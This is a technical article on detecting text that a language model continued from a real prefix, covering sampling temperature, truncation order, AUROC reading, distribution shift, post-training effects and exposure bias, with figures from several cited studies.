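# Detecting text that a language model has continued itself: sampling temperature and distribution shift

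## What is being detected, and against what

Given the opening of a real document (the prefix), a language model can continue it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The opening then has two endings, the real continuation written by the author and the sampled continuation written by the model. The detection task is to tell them apart. It interests people who build detectors of unfamiliar text because the two endings share an opening and, at least at the start, a topic and a style. The experimenter can also make the sampled ending stray further by raising a setting called the sampling temperature.

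### One prefix, several endings

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) includes several endings for the same prefix, a line announcing the abstract of a research paper titled "Adaptive Morphological Reconstruction for Seeded Image Segmentation". This line constrains the ending less than the first sentences of the abstract would, but it serves the same purpose. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta.

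The real abstract begins "Morphological reconstruction (MR) is often employed by seeded image segmentation algorithms". It then explains that the technique can discard seeds the algorithm needs, proposes an adaptive version and lists its advantages.

At temperature 0.9, the model described "a new Adaptive Morphological Reconstruction(SAR) algorithm", a five-step method for medical images that outperforms others in experiments. The abbreviation does not match the name and the steps lack detail, but a hurried reader would probably accept the text. At 1.2, the text begins almost normally with "Seeded image segmentation is an useful task in many areas for decades", but about a hundred words later it reads "spoiler realism greatly absence-wide sight coronerg booster upbringing". At the lower temperature of 0.5, the model instead repeated its claims, then reproduced the prefix and started again.

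### How the model writes, and what a detector can measure

At every position a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The program samples by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and running the model again to get the probabilities for the next token. Before each draw, the program applies the temperature, T, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This changes nothing at T = 1, but a higher T flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often.

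The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average surprisal expected before seeing the token. If a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the most likely token has a surprisal of 0.69, each of the two rarest has 2.08, and the entropy is 1.21. Sampling at temperature T = 2 changes the probabilities to roughly 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. If the sampled tokens are still scored with the original probabilities, their average surprisal rises to 1.39, and perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, rises from 3.4 to 4.0. In general, tokens drawn at T = 1 have an average surprisal equal to the entropy, and tokens drawn above T = 1 have a higher average surprisal.

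The network computes activations, a vector of numbers for each token at each layer, before it produces its probabilities. A detector can use the model's output probabilities or its activations, and Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) sort detectors partly on that basis in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*. The scoring model is the model whose probabilities or activations the detector uses. It may differ from the generator, the model that wrote the text.

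### Reading an AUROC

Most detectors return a score, and someone then has to choose a threshold. AUROC measures how well the score separates generated text from real text without a threshold. If higher scores are meant to indicate generated text, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 means the ordering is perfect, 0.5 means it is no better than chance, and a value near 0 means the score separates the two almost perfectly but in the wrong direction.

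Detectors often rank human and generated text in the wrong order. Dubois and Yvon's team tested Binoculars, a detector that treats unusually low surprisal as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Its AUROC was 0.993 for text sampled at T = 0.5 and 0.945 at T = 0.9, but 0.020 at T = 1.1 and 0.002 at T = 1.3. At T = 1.3, nearly every generated text was more surprising than nearly every human one, so reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC from 0.002 to 0.998. Fast-DetectGPT, a related detector, scored 0.369 at T = 1.1. Reversing its sign would raise that only to 0.631, so it separates the two kinds of text weakly in either direction.

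Reversing the sign of the score only helps someone who knows in advance whether the generated texts will be too predictable or too surprising. Suppose half of them come from T = 0.5 and half from T = 1.3. For a fixed set of human texts, the AUROC of a mixed batch is the weighted average of its parts, so Binoculars would have an AUROC of about 0.497, close to guessing, although its score separates each half from human text almost perfectly. A lower threshold for text that is too predictable and an upper one for text that is too surprising would catch both halves. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding the upper threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 therefore means that the score fails to order the texts when read in one direction, even if generated and human texts differ.

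Temperature can also reverse the signal that other detectors use. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) reports that above T = 1.2 machine text can fluctuate more than human text, so detectors that treat lower fluctuation as a sign of machine text get the two backwards. In *DetectLLM* (2023), an entropy score did worse than chance because it treated higher entropy as a sign of machine text, which was wrong at low temperatures.

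### Three questions that people confuse

Detecting a text's origin means deciding whether a human or a machine wrote it. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built *GLTR*, a tool that colours each word by how high it ranked among a language model's predictions. It raised students' accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. The tool depends on the assumption, stated in the paper, that generators draw mostly from their most likely words. This held for their GPT-2 samples, which used a temperature of 0.7 or kept only the top 40 predictions, but it fails when the temperature is raised.

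A detector can test for familiarity, meaning how closely a text resembles the data the detector was fitted to. This is out-of-distribution detection, and the result depends on which data the builders chose. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted their detector to machine text and counted whatever fell outside as human. They reasoned that human writing is too varied to model as one distribution, and reached an AUROC of 0.983 on the DeepFake benchmark. An ordinary human abstract is therefore unfamiliar to their detector, but it would be familiar to one fitted to scientific abstracts.

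*Temperature: did this text come from sampling above T = 1, or at T = 1?* Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, answers by maximum likelihood. A model's logits are its raw token scores before they become probabilities. The estimate is the T at which the logits of the tokens that appeared add up to the total the model would predict at that T:

Σ u(observed) = Σ E[u | T]

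The estimated temperature was usually close to the true one when the same model wrote and scored the text, though there were systematic errors at very low and high temperatures. When a different model scored the text, the estimate was sometimes almost unrelated to the true temperature.

The same equation also gives temperature estimates for human-written text, ranging from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for news stories and jokes. A human news story and a machine text sampled at T = 1.1 can therefore get the same estimate, so the estimate alone cannot establish whether a human or a model wrote the text.

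The table below compares the three endings from the image-segmentation example. The two familiarity columns are judgements from reading the passages, since nobody ran such detectors on them.

| Ending | Origin | Unlike scientific abstracts? | Unlike ordinary machine text? | Raised temperature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real abstract | Human | No | Yes, if Zeng and colleagues are right | No sampling took place |
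| Sampled at T = 0.9 | Machine | Slightly | No | No |
| Sampled at T = 1.2 | Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row poses a difficulty for the rule that outliers are human, because machine text sampled at a high enough temperature to fall outside the machine cluster could be labeled "human".

The opposite mistake occurs in practice. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a human-or-machine classifier with a strong AUROC that, at a usable threshold, confidently labelled most human text from unseen domains as machine-written. Its output reflected how familiar the text was rather than who or what wrote it. Dubois's group saw a milder case. Their trained classifier reached at least 95% accuracy at every sampling setting, but fell to 72% on average when they replaced the BBC articles among the human test texts with news from another collection and left the machine texts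 unchanged.

Comparing a T = 1.2 continuation with the real one varies origin and temperature together, so a detector that separates them may be responding to either. Samples at T = 1 serve as the control. In the Llama data, human text had a perplexity of 14.3, samples at T = 1 had 38.1, and samples at T = 1.2 had about 7,000, so some of the difference was already present at T = 1, but most of it came from raising the temperature. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, also found a gap at T = 1 with the older GPT-2 Large, with perplexities of 12.4 for human text and 22.7 for samples.

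### What kind of shift a continuation shows

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which text can be unfamiliar to a classifier. It divides the features of the input into semantic features, which carry information about the label, and background features, which do not. A semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the domain or style but not the labels, as when film reviews are replaced by book reviews, where "best" still signals praise. When both occur, Arora, Huang and He classify the shift by whichever dominates.

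Which detector works better depends on the type of shift. On a background shift, from short film-review snippets to full-length reviews, a perplexity score reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.662 for a score based on the classifier's confidence. On a semantic shift, to news categories missing from the training data, the confidence score did better, at 0.789 compared with 0.602 for perplexity.

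Strictly, neither "semantic shift" nor "background shift" fits a sampled continuation, because open-ended writing has no label to predict. The terms can be applied loosely if "semantic" means what the text is about and "background" means how it is written, and the printed examples then differ in the shift they show. The T = 0.9 abstract keeps the subject and the register, so it shows at most a small shift of either kind. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and sampled at T = 1. The continuation turned the animals into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and quoted a professor about their lunch. It keeps the news style but stops making sense, which is mostly a semantic shift. The T = 1.2 abstract gradually loses both style and sense, so the kind of shift depends on which part of the passage one reads.

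### "Close to the training manifold"

People often explain the difficulty of the task by saying that sampled text stays close to the training manifold, meaning that it produces activations near those produced by text like the training data. Each token's activations are a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to the manifold hypothesis, the points from real data gather near a surface of far fewer dimensions, much as towns lie on the two-dimensional surface of a three-dimensional globe.

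The evidence for this hypothesis about where activations lie is mixed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) supports it for activations after the first layer, using estimates of their dimension, but notes that the raw token embeddings (the vectors that enter the network) fail a statistical test of it. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only a local version, in which each small neighbourhood of meaning has its own smooth patch. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites work by Wurgaft and colleagues in which pushing activations off the surface could destroy a model's fluency. That result is suggestive, but the experimenters altered the activations directly, so it doesn't show where activations fall when a model simply reads an odd token.

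Closeness to the surface also does not determine whether a text is typical, because a passage could lie exactly on the surface but in a region where real text is rare.

### Who needs the answer, and the claim

Operators of deployed models want a warning when text falls outside the range in which the model is reliable, so that the system can abstain or call in a person. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, call such detection critical for reliable deployment, but in their results it still works much better on some tasks than on others. At a 95% true positive rate, their method cut the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation task. Much of the text that a deployed model's monitor checks is on-policy, meaning that the model wrote it itself. People who assemble training data may instead want to remove machine-written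 pages, or just the garbled ones.

Sampled continuations can also be used to test the detectors, since a detector that detects a change of language or genre may still miss a slighter shift. Arora and colleagues tried their detectors on an existing dataset, the Stress Test. In one part of it, Naik and colleagues had added the phrase "and true is true" to ordinary test sentences. The perplexity detector missed this shift, scoring 0.424. A simple word-count classifier that had seen examples of the altered text scored 0.998, so the shift was plain enough in the data. Raising the temperature step by step gives a graded version of such a test. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) uses nearly this set-up, with 128-token prefixes from web pages and 128-token continuations, some of them from GPT-2-medium at T = 1.6. MAUVE, a standard measure of how closely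 generated text matches human text, gave the T = 1.6 continuations a higher score than the human ones.

The claim to be tested is that sampled continuations are hard to detect, even at a raised temperature, because they keep the style and syntax of the training data. The reasoning is that this similarity keeps their activations near the training manifold and their tokens fairly unsurprising, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar text finds little. Any one of these steps could fail while the others hold. The claim is also usually stated without a temperature, a truncation setting (whether the sampler first removes unlikely tokens), a length, or the names of the generator and the scoring model.

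## Making the test continuations

A detector can separate real continuations from sampled ones using differences unrelated to sampling, such as length or subject. A good test set removes these confounds, so that only the generator and its settings can explain the detector's success.

### The procedure

1. Choose the prefixes. Take documents from a single source and cut each one between two words, leaving enough text after the cut for the real continuation. Documents that appeared after the generator's training ended are best. A model may have memorised older ones, which would make their real continuations unusually predictable.

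2. Keep the real continuations as the in-distribution set. Some serve to fit the detector and the rest to test it. Because they come from the same documents as the prefixes, a detector gains nothing by recognising a genre or a publisher. All endings of one prefix belong on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, or the detector may recognise the subject. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, split their texts individually, and they acknowledge that their main results therefore don't establish how well detection works on unseen prompts.

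3. Sample from the same prefixes, at T = 1 and at each higher temperature, with every other setting unchanged. Sharing the prefixes removes differences in the starting subject. The samples at T = 1 are the control for temperature.

4. Match the lengths. Cut both endings of a prefix to the same number of tokens, and if the generator stopped early, shorten the real ending too. Otherwise a detector can use length itself, or a statistic that depends on length, such as the share of words that occur only once.

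5. Remove the prefix, or keep it as context and score only the suffix. Both versions contain the same prefix, so including it in an average dilutes the difference between them. With 128 tokens of prefix and 128 of continuation, the difference halves. Removing the prefix altogether makes a harder test, because the detector can no longer notice that the continuation has left the subject.

6. Add a gross control, such as the real continuation with its words shuffled. This has the right words and the right length but no grammar. If a detector misses it, the detector is probably too weak for its failure on sampled text to mean much. A detector that only counts words will always miss shuffling, so random words from the vocabulary are a better control for that kind. It also helps to compare one half of the real continuations with the other. The AUROC should be near 0.5, and a clearly different value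 points to a fault in the set-up.

Tokenisation can also reveal which texts were sampled. A tokeniser always splits a given text into the same tokens, but sampling at high temperature may build a word from unusual tokens. Saving both endings as plain text and tokenising them again removes this clue.

### What temperature does to unlikely tokens

If the model gives a token v the probability p(v), its probability at temperature T is

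p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Dividing every logit by T before converting the logits to probabilities gives the same result. The ranking of the tokens never changes.

The flattening at higher temperatures matters because a vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens, together called the tail. Suppose that one token has probability 0.95 and 50,000 others have probability 0.000001 each, for a total of 0.05. At T = 1.2, the weight of the likely token rises only to 0.958, but the weight of each unlikely token rises tenfold to 0.00001, so all 50,000 together weigh 0.5. The tail's share of the draws is then 0.5 / (0.958 + 0.5), or 34%.

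| Temperature | Tail's share of draws | Chance that 20 tokens include none from the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 1.1 | 15.5% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 34.3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | practically zero |

The last column assumes that all 20 positions have the same distribution. In real text, the next word is sometimes nearly certain and sometimes hard to predict, so the figures are only illustrative. But they show why a step of 0.1 can turn a mostly clean sentence into one that almost certainly contains a stray word.

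The temperature setting is a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Programs apply it to one token at a time, which is different from raising the probability of the whole passage to the power 1/T. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example in which raising the temperature this way lowers the entropy of the text.

Raising the temperature can lower the entropy of a text. Suppose a two-word text starts with A (probability 0.9), after which 1,000 words are equally likely, or with B (probability 0.1), after which only one word is possible. The entropy of the text is 6.54 at T = 1. At T = 2 the probability of B rises to 0.25, so the second word is more often fixed by the first, and the entropy falls to 5.74. Language models don't usually behave like this, but the description of a test set should include a measured property of the texts, such as their average surprisal, as well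 as the temperature.

### Truncation, and why its order matters

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before each draw and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set is small when the model is confident and large when it isn't.
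- Min-p sets its cut-off relative to the most likely token. At a setting of 0.05, it drops any token with less than a twentieth of that token's probability.

Truncating before or after applying temperature gives the same result with top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but the order can make a large difference with top-p and min-p.

Suppose three plausible words have probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, the same tail of 50,000 tokens shares the rest, and the settings are top-p with p = 0.9 and T = 1.2. If truncation comes first, it keeps the three plausible words and drops the whole tail. Temperature then changes their shares from 63%, 26% and 11% to 59%, 28% and 13%. This makes the sampling slightly more varied, but it still cannot pick a nonsensical word from the tail.

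If temperature is applied first, the tail grows to 31% of the probability before truncation. The three plausible words then hold only 69%, so top-p has to keep almost 34,000 tail tokens to reach 90%, and about 23% of draws still come from the tail. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) also describes how top-p can let in low-probability tokens at higher temperatures and produce incoherent text.

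La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, measured the effect of the order on Llama-3.1-8B, in the version that Meta trained to follow instructions. The test was a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which the model had to reason through in writing. At T = 0.7 without truncation it answered 48% correctly. At T = 1.3 the result depended on the truncation:

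| Sampling at T = 1.3 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 7% |
| Top-p 0.95, after temperature | 16% |
| Top-k 40 | 27% |
| Top-p 0.95, before temperature | 37.5% |

Accuracy is an indirect measure of fluency, but a good one here, because most of the model's errors came from its text turning into gibberish before it reached an answer.

A test of raised temperature itself needs untruncated sampling. Truncating before applying temperature suits a test of text that is fluent but less predictable than usual. Either way, the builder should record the order of truncation and temperature, and check for truncation that the software adds by default. La Rosa ran the models with llama.cpp, which by default truncates before applying temperature, with top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. La Rosa switched these off by listing the wanted samplers in every request. Garcés Arias and colleagues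 let their main experiment inherit their software's defaults, and they warn that the real truncation could be stricter than the label on each setting.

At T = 1, the samples' average surprisal should equal the average entropy. If it is clearly lower, the software is probably truncating the distribution. This comparison only works if the model that generated the samples also scores them, with the prefix kept as context.

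### The human words that truncation excludes

Not all unlikely tokens are mistakes. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the truncation limit. The writer's token typically ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally chose tokens that ranked far lower.

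| Truncation setting | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

Most of the loss falls on content words. In a separate analysis with three GPT-2 models, a limit of k = 50 excluded 24.4% of the tokens in content words but only 2.7% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". This is probably because many different content words can fit in the same place. After "the museum bought a", for example, the model has to spread its probability over dozens of nouns, so the one the writer chose can fall outside the top 50.

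Truncation therefore itself makes the two endings differ, because the real one contains tokens that the sampler could never have produced. If token exclusions were independent, a 100-token human passage would have about a one in 5,000 chance of staying within the top k = 50 tokens throughout. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that they aren't fully independent, so the true chance is probably higher.

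A high temperature has the opposite effect, giving too many rare words instead of too few.

Looser truncation generally makes sampled text harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained simple classifiers on two features, the average log-probability of a text and the variety of its word sequences. The AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.924 as they raised k from 1 to 15, and from 0.978 to 0.935 as they raised p from 0.6 to 0.95.

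They also tried rules that remove only tokens below a probability floor. With a floor of 0.0003, the sampler kept about as many tokens on average as top-p with p = 0.9 (91 against 86), but excluded only 4.2% of human tokens, compared with 8.8% for top-p. These floors lowered the AUROC by up to 0.16 for text from Qwen2-7B, though some of them made detection slightly easier for GPT2-XL.

The share of human tokens outside each limit was close to the probability that the models placed outside it. With top-p at 0.95, for example, about 4% of the probability and 4.7% of the human tokens fell outside. So when the context is human text, sampling at T = 1 picks tail tokens about as often as people do. Writers usually have a reason for choosing a rare word, while the sampler picks among rare words by chance. Above T = 1, it also picks them more often than people do.

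### Text statistics for one small base model

Dubois and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They drew 2,000 human-written English texts at random from RAID, a detection benchmark, covering 11 kinds of writing. For each text, they gave the matching prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, which is trained only to predict text and not further trained as an assistant. They generated 74,000 texts using 37 sampling settings: plain sampling at T = 1, plus six values each of temperature, top-k, top-p, a repetition penalty and two other truncation rules. They deleted the prompts from the saved texts, capped the output at 512 tokens to bring the lengths close to those of the human texts, and used half the data for training and half for testing.

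The diversity measure in the table, MTLD, is roughly the number of words a text runs before repetition brings the share of different words down to 72%. Higher values mean less repetition.

| Setting | Perplexity | Diversity (MTLD) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14.3 | 95 | 389 |
| T = 0.5 | 2.6 | 28 | 422 |
| T = 0.7 | 4.1 | 39 | 387 |
| T = 0.9 | 11.1 | 70 | 378 |
| T = 1.0 | 38.1 | 121 | 376 |
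| T = 1.1 | 612 | 685 | 384 |
| T = 1.2 | 7,049 | 7,081 | 412 |
| T = 1.3 | 14,476 | 15,265 | 443 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 | 51 | 358 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 103 | 386 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 10.4 | 70 | 376 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 19.1 | 84 | 372 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 428 | 396 |

Human text falls between the text sampled at T = 0.9 and at T = 1.0 on both perplexity and diversity. Perplexity rises sixteenfold between T = 1.0 and T = 1.1. At T = 1.2 and T = 1.3, the diversity values exceed the length of the texts, which is possible because the formula extrapolates when a text hardly repeats itself. Two words picked at random from a human text are the same 0.66% of the time, but only 0.02% of the time at T = 1.3, so even common words like "the" are mostly missing.

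A few extreme texts probably dominate some of the average perplexities. Top-k sampling with k = 1,000 gives a higher perplexity than plain sampling at T = 1, even though it only removes unlikely tokens. The median perplexity or the average surprisal would be less sensitive to extreme texts.

The lengths also match only on average. Texts at T = 1.3 are 14% longer than the human ones, enough to help a detector somewhat, so cutting each pair to the same length is safer than setting a common cap. The repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared, should stay off because even the mildest value raised perplexity to 108 with no change in temperature.

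Dubois and colleagues judged the texts generated at temperatures of 1.1 and above to be nonsensical. Setting temperature to 0.5, top-p to 0.3 or top-k to 10 gave fluent but repetitive sentences. The settings closest to human diversity were a temperature of 1.0, a top-k of 100 and a top-p of 0.95. The experiment varied one setting at a time, so none of its texts combine a raised temperature with truncation.

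### Larger and post-trained models

Most models in use have had post-training, further training that teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This concentrates their probabilities on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effect in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor. This is roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing between, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy. In the Llama models they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, post-training divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

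The tail example shows why such a model can tolerate a higher temperature. Suppose post-training lowers the probability of each of the 50,000 unlikely tokens from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and raises that of the likely token from 0.95 to 0.9995. At T = 1.2, the tail's share is 1.1% instead of 34%. It reaches 5%, its share in the first example at T = 1, only when the temperature is about 1.34.

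Other measurements agree that post-training narrows a model's output, sometimes by more than a change in temperature does:

- *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the variety of meanings in a model's answers fell by 62% from the base model to a post-trained version. Sampling the base model at T = 0.6 instead of 1.0, with a looser top-p, reduced it by only 11%.
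- *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning lowered entropy more in larger models. It also raised their log loss, so real text became more surprising to them.
- *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports lower entropy after instruction tuning in every pair of models tested, though the only task was to pick a number.

Fewer studies directly compare how base and post-trained models respond to temperature. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) tested one base model and two instruction-tuned models on arithmetic problems, without truncating the sampling distribution. The base model's accuracy fell from 5.8% when always taking the most likely token to 3.8% when sampling at T = 1, while the other two stayed at about 12% and 30%. This is weak evidence because the models differ in much more than their tuning and no run went above T = 1.

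La Rosa did go higher, with thirteen post-trained models of up to 12 billion parameters. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, without truncation, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. Three models also ran at higher temperatures:

| Correct answers on MMLU-Pro | T = 0.7 | T = 1.3 | T = 1.5 | T = 1.7 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
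| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 57% | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 60% | 24% | 6% | 0% |

(The 3% for Llama comes from a separate run from the 7% given earlier.)

Post-training alone therefore doesn't guarantee tolerance. Different developers post-trained Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from the same base model. At T = 1.3, Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38, so the kind of post-training matters. Of two newer models released in 2026, Qwen3.5-9B lost 29 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 5. La Rosa doesn't identify the cause.

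Results for commercial models are similar but less detailed. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ideas at T = 1.5 were still usable but hardly more varied than at T = 1, and that its output at T = 2.0 was often garbled. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of simulated shoppers, found that its model's answers became erratic above T = 1.8. The experiment is impossible on some newer models, such as gpt-5.6-sol, because users can't change the temperature.

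Raising the temperature may also change the output very little. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy per word of several models' output barely changed between T = 0.3 and T = 1.5 and stayed below that of written American English (about 0.6 against 0.72).

None of these studies reports the perplexity of long, open-ended continuations from a post-trained model above T = 1, so anyone building a test set has to measure it for their own model. If the prefix is sent as a chat message, a post-trained model may also write a word like "Sure" before continuing the passage, and a detector could learn to rely on that opening. Giving the model the bare prefix, or deleting such openings, avoids this confound.

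For a small base model sampled without truncation, temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 give fluent text, 1.0 is borderline, and 1.2 and above give nonsense. The interesting range for testing a detector, where text changes from fluent to nonsense, is narrow, so steps of 0.05 between 0.9 and 1.2 would be more useful than a jump from 1.0 to 1.5. For a post-trained model, this change may happen anywhere from just above 1.0 to nearly 2.0, so at T = 1.3 one post-trained model can produce readable prose and another nonsense, which are quite different tests for a detector.

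## How far a continuation drifts as it grows

The tail example in the previous section treated each draw separately. In a real continuation, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so an odd word changes the predictions for everything that follows. If the model returns to normal text after such a word, a long continuation is about as unusual as a short one, but if it doesn't, the text gets stranger and easier to detect as it grows.

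### Why errors might compound

During training, a language model predicts each token from the real tokens before it. When it generates text, it predicts from tokens it produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that a small error will create a context slightly unlike anything in the training data, which will lead the model to make a larger error, and that the text will drift further and further from real text.

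One reply is that the training objective is already the right one. Tianxing He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, point out that lowering the log loss on real text also lowers the divergence between real passages and the model's own. If that divergence reached zero, the two would be statistically identical. Real models always have some divergence, so it matters how quickly it builds up as a passage gets longer.

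### Recovery after a distorted prefix

To measure this, He and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and varied the text it had to continue. Each text began with a short real prompt, followed by a longer prefix of real text, the model's own text, real text with its words shuffled, or random words. If errors compound, the model should write worse after its own text than after real text, and very badly after shuffled or random words.

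In the samples, the model wrote about as well after 100 tokens of its own text as after real text. It still wrote fairly good text after shuffled words, and even after random words its output had basic sentence structure. The researchers call this ability self-recovery.

They then had the model write 20 tokens after prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens. They scored the results with standard measures such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with real text.

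| Prefix | How much better the model did with a real prefix |
|---|---|
| The model's own text | About 1% or less |
| Real text with 30% of its tokens replaced at random | About 10% |
| Real text, shuffled | 6% (20 tokens) to 10% (60 tokens) |

The 1% difference did not grow with the length of the prefix. When the model continued a shuffled prefix, the damage from the shuffling shrank as the continuation grew. Human raters, who scored 250 continuations per condition from 0 to 5, also found little difference between continuations of real and model-written prefixes. After 60-token prefixes, they rated the quality of the writing 3.61 with a real prefix and 3.59 with the model's own, and its fit with the context 3.93 and 3.80.

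The evidence comes from a small model, pieces of only 20 tokens, and sampling at T = 1, where the model's own text is only mildly unusual. Sampling at a higher temperature is more like the test with random replacements, except that the sampler keeps adding errors, so the model never gets a stretch without errors in which to recover.

### Errors over 512 tokens

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, looked at longer texts and reached the opposite conclusion. (This is a different Arora from the one who studied semantic and background shifts.) They used a result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. If the average error per token on real text is ε, the total error over n generated tokens lies between two limits:

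nε ≤ total error ≤ n²ε

At the lower limit, an error has no effect on later tokens, while at the upper limit it can spoil all of them.

In one experiment, the smallest GPT-2 model continued 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each, writing up to 512 tokens. The true distribution of text is unknown, so a GPT-2 model with further training on Wikipedia stood in for it. The error at each token was the difference between the two models' predictions. The total error grew faster than the length of the text, and the table gives its excess over the lower limit.

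| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Most likely token every time | 61% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 39% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% |
| Sampling at T = 1.2 | 25% |

The figures are much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, although Arora and colleagues call the growth near-quadratic. The upper limit would allow an excess of about 51,000% over 512 tokens. The results may also be compatible with self-recovery. If the excess grows in proportion to length, 39% at 512 tokens corresponds to less than 5% at 60 tokens, which the earlier experiment could easily have missed. This comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things.

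The low figure for T = 1.2 is consistent with the claim that raising the temperature keeps text close to normal, but doesn't establish it, because the measure only compares two models' predictions in the same context and ignores how normal that context is. Both are GPT-2 models, so they may respond to garbled text in much the same way, which would produce a small error. The researchers' explanation is that some randomness keeps the model out of repetitive loops, and both explanations could be true.

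### Entropy calibration

A measure called entropy calibration is more useful for detection. A model is calibrated in this sense if its entropy over its own generations equals its log loss on real text:

average of −log p(token) over sampled text = average of −log p(token) over real text

The difference between the two sides is the calibration error. At T = 1, it is also the average signal available to a surprisal-based detector if the generator is the scoring model. The perplexity gap between GPT-2 Large's samples and human text, given in the first section, implies an error of about 0.6 per token.

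Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* and tested four models. They started each from real text, sampled several hundred continuations and measured the entropy at successive positions. For GPT-2, the exponential of the entropy had reached 61.2 by the 700th word, compared with a perplexity of 23.7 on real text. The corresponding figures for the other three models were 93.1 compared with 58.3, 49.4 with 29.8, and 34.7 with 28.1.

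They also proved a limit on the calibration error. Here ε is the model's divergence from the truth, meaning the extra surprisal per token that it has on real text compared with a perfect model. Cao, Valiant and Liang, in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give the limit at step t in a short form:

ε + √(εt)

The first term is the model's ordinary error. The second comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the average of a bounded quantity can differ between two distributions, in proportion to the square root of the divergence between them. Over t tokens the divergence adds up to εt, so the second term is √(εt). For a model with ε = 0.01, the two terms sum to 0.11 at the first token, 1.01 at the 100th and about 3.2 at the 1,000th.

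The short form leaves out some factors. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of M tokens, the limit that Braverman and colleagues proved is

√(2ε(n+1)) · (log M + log(1/ε)/n)

With ε = 0.01, from about 50 tokens onwards, this exceeds log M, the highest entropy any model can have. Beyond that length, a low log loss on real text guarantees nothing about the entropy of generated text.

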